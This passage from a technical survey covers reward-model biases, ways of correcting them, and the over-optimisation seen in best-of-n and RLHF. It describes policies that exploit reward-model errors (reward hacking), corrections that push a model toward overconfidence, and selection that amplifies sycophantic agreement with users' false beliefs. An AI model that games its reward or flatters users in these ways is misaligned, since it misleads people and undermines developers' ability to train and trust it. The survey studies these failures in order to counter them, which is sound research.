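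Finally, they measured how typical each of 4,800 outputs was of each of ten language models' writing, compared with the other nine. The five reward models' scores each correlated weakly with these measures, at about 0.1 on average. All five gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This could reflect a preference for familiar style, which would resemble discriminators' use of cues to a text's source. But the ten models included much weaker ones, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, so text typical of the 7B model may have scored higher because it was better.

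Formatting can mislead a reward model in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows two answers to a question about why leaves change color. One is long, uses bold text and mentions a made-up "autumn hormone", while the other is short and correct. FsfairX, a reward model from 2024, scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.03 against −3.05. On RewardBench, it ranked 91% of pairs correctly when the preferred output had more exclamation marks and 71% when it had fewer. The two groups contain different questions, so the whole gap can't be attributed to punctuation.

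### What a linear correction removes

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases from finished reward models without retraining them. The correction changes h, the vector that the scoring head turns into a score. To find a direction for length, the researchers averaged the vectors of the verbose solutions and those of the concise ones, took the difference, and scaled it to a length of 1. Calling this direction p, the correction is

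corrected h = h − α (p · h) p,

where α = 1 removes everything that lies along p. Suppose the head has a weight of 0.5 along p, and that h has a component of 4 along p for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. The correction lowers the verbose answer's score by 2.0 and the concise answer's by 0.5, which removes a gap of 1.5. The rest of each score stays the same.

This worked well for length in most of the models. The AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. But the DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because length had been its only useful signal.

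It also worked for hedging, where the average loss of accuracy fell to less than 2 points in every model. Confidence still affected the corrected models' rankings. On MMLU questions that Skywork Llama 8B ranked correctly, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one 65% of the time, down from almost 100%. On questions it ranked wrongly, the rate fell from 99% to 34%.

Fein and colleagues list position among the biases that a linear correction can reduce, but their evidence comes mostly from the DeBERTa model. On arithmetic, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 28 points to 4. For the newer models, it fell by at most 3 points on any benchmark and sometimes did not fall.

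The correction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They measured the correlation between this choice and whether the model had ranked that question's answers correctly. The full correction raised the correlation for Skywork Qwen 8B from 0.18 to 0.39 but lowered it for Skywork Llama 8B from 0.35 to 0.13. The Llama model's preferred label already carried some information about correctness, and the correction removed much of it. With α = 0.5, the correlation stayed at 0.35.

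The method did not reliably correct sycophancy. The researchers found a direction that separated agreement with the user from disagreement, but a user's suggestion can be right. On questions from BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, removing this direction from Skywork Qwen 8B cut its agreement with wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%, but it also cut agreement with correct suggestions from 57% to 17% on questions the model had ranked wrongly without a suggestion. For the AllenAI model on arithmetic, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. A correction would have to distinguish justified from unjustified agreement, and no single direction in these models separates the two well. Fein and colleagues also consider the bias toward model style too entangled with content for a simple linear correction.

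The corrections only slightly reduced accuracy on general benchmarks. Applying several together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The practical benefit was also small. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to new GSM8K problems, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, and accuracy with the other four changed by 0.2 points or less.

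### Editing neurons and penalizing length

Shinoda and colleagues change individual neurons instead of a direction. Their method, CIRM, covers five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature. When the reward model scores an output, they set each of these neurons to its median activity over the examples. This estimates what the score would be if all outputs were alike in these features. The method assumes that the selected neurons encode little else, which correlation does not guarantee.

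The table compares CIRM with two older corrections for length, all applied to the reward model FsfairX. One subtracts 0.001 points per character. The other uses regression to estimate how scores change with length across a dataset, then subtracts the estimated effect. All results are percentages. The first three columns show accuracy on RewardBench. The last two show how a Llama 3 8B policy trained on the reward model's preferences fared against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

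| Correction | Preferred output longer | Preferred output shorter | All pairs | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 77.9 | 86.7 | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| Length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 89.7 | 46.9 | 44.0 |
| Regression | 93.5 | 86.0 | 90.1 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| CIRM | 95.3 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 51.2 | 39.5 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids the usual trade-off, in which a correction helps when the better output is shorter and hurts when it is longer. On RewardBench, it avoids this largely because it changes very little. The tuned version edits about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons, and accuracy on pairs where the shorter output was preferred rose by only 0.1 points. The simple length penalty gained 7.2 points on those pairs, lost 1.7 on pairs where the longer output was preferred, and was 3 points better overall.

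The trained policies give stronger evidence for CIRM, which improved both their raw and length-controlled win rates. The gains were larger with a second reward model, GRM, in which CIRM edited about 21,000 neurons. With GRM, the raw win rate rose from 47.5% to 50.1% and the length-controlled rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. The length penalty raised the length-controlled rate further, to 44.5%, but lowered the raw rate to 40.2%. Which correction looks best therefore depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers is a bias.

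### Rubric rewards with constrained weights

Both approaches require the developer to locate a bias inside a network. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, instead built a reward from named criteria. They had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An LLM judge scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. They fitted the weights to rankings that a language model produced using the constitution as a guide.

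When Gemma 3 12B ranked the responses, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. A conventional reward model could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing, but here the developer can see the weight and change it.

Gaebler and colleagues had policies rate poems and mathematical solutions after the user said they liked or disliked them. Penalizing sycophancy greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings, as it did for written arguments, which were not used in training. Some difference remained, partly because the judge makes mistakes scoring sycophancy.

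A developer can also constrain the weights before fitting them. Gaebler and colleagues required weights of at least zero on desirable behaviors and at most zero on undesirable ones, except for two criteria on political argument. The data then determines how much each behavior matters, but can't make the model reward an undesirable one. The results were similar without the constraint.

The choice of criteria can block a bias even without constrained signs. The researchers corrupted a growing share of preference labels so that they favored job recommendations in line with gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models then gave more stereotyped job and movie recommendations, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has a criterion for whether a response treats men and women differently, but none for which of them it favors. The fitted reward therefore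 could not directly represent the stereotype, although it could still have learned it through correlated criteria.

These experiments trained the policies by rejection sampling from a fixed set of candidates, which applied little optimization pressure. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that under reinforcement learning, a behavior missing from the rubric could become a new way to earn a high score.

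### When one correction produces another bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed this kind of shift after correcting for length. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, and the reward was the score from Skywork Llama 8B minus a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. The table shows averages over four runs with no penalty and four with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
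|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of stated confidence for correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change measurably. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

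Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a redirection of optimization pressure. Features such as length and confidence are correlated, so removing one from the reward changes how far training pushes the other. A simplified case shows how. Suppose length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 across the starting policy's outputs, follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of −0.5, because hedging takes up space. Suppose also that the reward adds 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 points per unit of confidence. With a KL penalty and β = 1, the optimal policy shifts the averages as follows:

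change in length = 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

change in confidence = 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.

The reward for confidence raises confidence directly, while the reward for length lowers it indirectly by the same amount, so the two effects cancel out. If a developer deletes the length term, length falls by 0.25 and confidence rises by 0.5. The reward model already rewarded confidence, but the length bias had kept this from affecting the policy.

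The experiment fits this account but doesn't prove it. The same reward model strongly penalized hedging in the tests by Fein and colleagues, but hedges also add tokens, so a length penalty would discourage them even if the reward model didn't favor confidence. Shorter answers might also be less accurate because they leave less room to work out the facts. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes confidence would help separate these explanations.

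A test on a fixed set of outputs can't detect the problem. In such a test, deleting the length term brings the estimated weight on length to zero and leaves the one on confidence unchanged, so the correction looks successful. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can detect the problem, even a score that uses the true quality of each output. In their proof, only the starting policy varies, while the reward model, the correction and the test set stay the same. Depending on the starting policy, the correction improves the trained policy, replaces one bias with another, or makes the trained policy worse.

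They also retested the regression method from the comparison with CIRM. This method had scored highest on RewardBench for FsfairX. Across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n compares only outputs for the same prompt, and within prompts, the correction left all four newer reward models favoring shorter outputs. Three had a stronger length bias than before. With the AllenAI model, the accuracy of the chosen GSM8K solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

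The linear correction of Fein and colleagues improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models, but the corrected AllenAI model had a win rate of only 46% against its uncorrected version.

Among 30 published works on correcting such biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. This is a demanding standard, because it requires measuring features that the correction did not target. Twelve of the works did report a real improvement in the trained or selected outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers run the corrected reward model in best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two starting policies from different families, and report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside quality. Even these tests can rule out substitution only for the features that the developer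 measures.

### Length as a sign of content

All these corrections treat a preference for length as a mistake, but longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for. In a 2025 analysis cited by Fein and colleagues, Hu and co-authors separate how desirable an answer is from how much information it holds. They conclude that much of the apparent length bias arises because longer answers tend to hold more information.

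On RewardBench 2, all four newer reward models tended to give longer outputs higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Yet the same models gave lower scores to verbose versions of correct mathematical solutions. Both findings can hold if long outputs in the benchmark usually contain more useful content and the rewritten solutions contained mostly padding. A developer who saw only the positive correlation might add a length penalty to a reward model that already penalized padding too heavily.

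The most direct way to separate length from content is to rewrite a solution while keeping its answer correct. This lets Fein and colleagues define the bias precisely, since extra words alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. The method works best in mathematics, where a program can check that the answer has not changed. For open-ended questions, it is hard to tell whether a longer rewrite added information or filler. Comparing candidates for the same prompt removes the effect of prompts that need long answers, but the longer candidate may still be more complete.

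Correcting for length bias can also make a reward model's bias toward flattery worse. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Disagreement evidently takes more explaining, so a penalty on length could favor flattery.

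Whether a reward model should use length also depends on what the scores are for. In the example at the start of this section, the correct answer was longer in 70% of pairs. If the network can identify the correct answer from its content only 65% of the time, a ranker that follows length will choose correctly more often than one that ignores it, as long as the candidates come from the same source as those pairs. Once a policy trains on the scores, it can make answers longer without making them correct, and length stops being informative.

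## What picking the highest score does to a reward model's errors

If a reward model overrates some candidates and underrates others by the same amount, its scores are right on average. But best-of-n selects the candidate with the highest score, which is more likely to be one the model overrated.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and follow standard normal distributions. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the best of 16 candidates has an expected score of 1.41 × 1.77 ≈ 2.50. Quality and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of this, or 1.25. The winner's score therefore exceeds its true quality by 1.25 on average, even though the average error over all candidates is zero.

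Selection still helps, since a randomly chosen candidate has an expected quality of 0. This reward model needs about 100 candidates to reach an expected quality of 1.77, which a perfect one would reach with 16.

With errors of this kind, more candidates never hurt, because half of every increase in the winning score is quality. More candidates can hurt when an error always favors the same kind of output. Suppose another reward model measures quality perfectly, except on the 1% of candidates that contain an invented statistic. These have a true quality of 0, but the model scores them above everything else. Best-of-n picks one of them whenever the sample contains any, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

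| n | Winning score, random errors | Winner's quality, random errors | Winners with an invented statistic | Winner's quality, systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 15% | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

The reward model with the systematic error performs better than the other at n = 16 but worse at n = 100. At n = 1,000, its choices are no better than random.

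Some systematic errors don't cause a decline. If the error in the first example were a bonus for length, and length were unrelated to quality, the winner's expected quality would still be 1.25 at n = 16 and would still rise with n. But the winners would also be 1.25 standard deviations longer than average on every prompt. Random errors don't produce this pattern because they favor different features each time.

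### How far best-of-n moves from the policy

The usual formula for the KL divergence between the winners and the policy's ordinary outputs is

KL(best-of-n ‖ policy) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 (before rounding, 1.835). At n = 1,000, it is only 5.91.

The formula follows from how selection changes each output's probability. Let u be the share of the policy's outputs that score lower than a given output. That output beats n − 1 other candidates with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it can appear in any of the n positions, so selection multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 16, the factor is 16 for the best output, 3.3 for one at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 for the median. The average logarithm of this factor over the winners is log n − (n − 1)/n.

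The formula is exact if scores have a continuous distribution, so that ties never happen. A language model's outputs are discrete, and the same text can appear several times among the candidates, so the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence. At a temperature of 0, for example, every candidate is the same and the true divergence is 0 for any n.

With ten equally likely outputs that all have different scores, the exact divergence at n = 16 is 1.73, close to the formula's 1.84. But the exact divergence can never exceed log 10 = 2.30, its value when the highest-scoring output is always chosen. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the two for 10 to 10,000 equally likely outputs and shows that the exact divergence levels off as n grows, while the formula keeps rising. The formula should therefore be a close bound for long answers with many possible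 wordings, but a poor one for questions with only a few possible answers.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated rater

Tracking true quality as n grows takes far more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They defined this "gold" model's score as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and used them either to select among a policy's outputs or to train the policy. Finally, they scored the resulting outputs with the gold model.

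The true reward rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d).

Here *a* describes the early gain and *b* describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. This is good evidence for the formula, at least in their setting.

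The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / (2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates. Lowering b to 0.20 moves the peak to d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. A small improvement in a reward model can therefore move the peak to a much larger number of candidates, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

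Larger reward models had a smaller b, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak reward for a given size. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the true reward, while four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift, but they did not test this explanation separately.

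Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their true rewards were more alike at equal reward model scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the true reward at a given divergence. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

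The experiment also leaves out some errors that real reward models have. The gold model gets the same prompt and output as the models that imitate it, so there is no hidden context, and its scores are never wrong because they define quality.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

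√(the smaller of log M and K).

Once K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving quality. For best-of-n, the useful number of candidates therefore grows with M, though the bounds leave open whether it grows in proportion to M or only to its square root. The gain grows very slowly. Increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise it by about 12%.

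They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Its derivation assumes that a comparison gives no information about outputs outside the dataset, but a reward model is supposed to generalize to new outputs. The close fit is therefore stronger evidence for the rule than the derivation is, although the fit was measured with a simulated rater.

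### Selecting for agreement

Sycophancy, one of the biases in the previous section, can come from raters who prefer answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured how often reward models favor such answers. In a typical prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and mentions believing that it can. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

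On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

They then applied best-of-n to another policy's responses. As n grew, the winning response endorsed the user's belief more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher than correction, and less often on prompts where correction had scored higher. Using more candidates therefore made answers more truthful on most prompts but less truthful on a large minority. An average over all prompts could hide this difference.

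The 30% to 40% may reflect more than a preference for agreement. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, so a reward model might have preferred an encouraging style. One of their example prompts asks for the model's favorite color, so there is no factual mistake to correct. Style is less of a problem for the best-of-n results, because those responses did not come from separate instructions to agree or correct.

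Average scores can also fail to predict which kind of response selection will favor. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0.41 and the other 10% score −4.60. The agreeing responses average −0.09, so correction looks better. But if the policy writes equal numbers of each kind, best-of-16 will almost always choose an agreeing response, because most of them outscore every correction. In the experiment, the averages did predict the direction of the change, but a developer can check it more directly by looking at the selected responses.

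Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep reinforcement learning from making agreement more common than in the starting policy. They did not test this penalty, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. Training against an imperfect detector could teach the policy to agree in ways the detector misses.

### Why pairwise accuracy can mislead

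Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it ranks the better of two outputs first. This test counts a mistake between two mediocre candidates the same as one that puts a bad candidate at the top. In the example at the start of this section, the reward model with random errors ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. The one that scores answers with invented statistics too highly ranks 99% correctly, because few pairs contain such an answer. Yet when each model's highest-scoring answer is chosen from 100 candidates, the less accurate model's choices are much better.

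*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) added a test closer to best-of-n, in which a reward model passes only if it scores the best response above every other response in a list. Reward models did 17.5 points worse on average on this test than on pairs. Some of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each comparison right would get three right only 51% of the time.

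To find which test predicts performance, Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose among five responses to prompts from other benchmarks. The quality of those choices generally correlated better with results on the list test than with results on pairs, and correlated poorly with scores on the older RewardBench. But their leaderboard includes only eight scalar reward models, so these correlations are imprecise. GPT-4 also supplied the quality ratings behind the test, and people agreed with its preferences only 75% to 78% of the time.

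*RewardBench 2* provides stronger evidence. Most of its questions require a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. The paper tested 113 reward models on this benchmark and also had each choose among 16 candidates from a single policy on seven other benchmarks. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so the benchmark may be less helpful for choosing between two good ones.

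The benchmark also includes questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". An arbitrary preference for one answer doesn't reduce accuracy here, but selection can magnify that preference. If a policy names each of the seven colors equally often and the reward model scores "red" slightly above the rest, best-of-16 sampling will return "red" 92% of the time instead of 14%.

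A reward model's accuracy is less informative about how well it trains a policy with reinforcement learning. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small T5 language models with reward models of varying accuracy, and the best policies came from moderately accurate ones. This is weak evidence for a paradox, because the study used a single dataset and judged the policies with other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate. There were also many moderately accurate reward models and only one most accurate one, so a moderate one would usually come first by luck alone. There is better evidence for the general point, including the earlier finding that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow if its scores vary too little. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores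 went with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* found that a reward model's accuracy affected the quality of the trained policy only up to a point. The paper used PPO to train the same initial policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality, about as good as one trained by DPO.

The model that the reward model was built from mattered more. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy in PPO training, despite high benchmark scores. This happened even though Tulu and Llama Instruct share the same Llama 3.1 base model, and weakening the KL penalty did not fix it. Best-of-n showed no similar drop, perhaps because it chooses only among outputs the policy already writes, while PPO moves the policy toward new ones. The researchers advise developers to apply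 a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of just using the finished reward model.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use fewer candidates. In the example with invented statistics, quality peaks at about 22 candidates. The winning score keeps rising past that point, so a developer can't find the peak from scores alone and has to compare winners at several values of n using a verifier or trusted raters. Cobbe and colleagues could find their peak, at about 400 candidates, because their problems had known answers. Using fewer candidates also reduces the improvement from ranking, though PARED's modest gain at n = 16 suggests that some rankers add little to begin with.

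An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, which reduces errors that they don't share. With four models whose errors are independent and as large as in the first example, the expected quality of the best of 16 rises from 1.25 to 1.58. If half of the error variance is common to all four, it rises only to 1.39, and adding more models can't raise it above 1.44. Reward models are likely to share errors, since they often learn from similar data. All four of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedged answers, so averaging their scores would preserve that bias.

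A pessimistic score rates an output lower when the reward model is uncertain about it, for example by using the lowest score from an ensemble of models. If three models give one output 3.5, 3.0 and 0.5, and all give another output 2.0, the first has the higher average but the second has the higher minimum. Using the minimum can protect against an output that only some of the models overrate, but it also penalizes good outputs that are unusual. It doesn't help when all the models give a bad output similarly high scores.

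Aouad and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which ensembles or pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. In one of these, Eisenstein and co-authors conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof that training on a pessimistic estimate can succeed where training on the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit fails, provided the comparisons cover the right outputs.

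The remaining option is to retrain the reward model on new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If the same total distance d is divided into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward increases by

b × d × log k.

Four rounds would add 1.39 × b × d. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment. PARED offers more direct evidence, since refitting its discriminator prevented most of the growth in length that a frozen one caused. But new comparisons can't correct a bias in the raters, such as a preference for agreement.

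In best-of-n, the policy doesn't change, so new random pairs would look much like the old ones. Labeling the winners is more informative. In the example with invented statistics, about 2% of random pairs contain an invented statistic, compared with 63% of the winners chosen from 100 candidates. A rater who checks the facts in ten winners would almost certainly find the problem.
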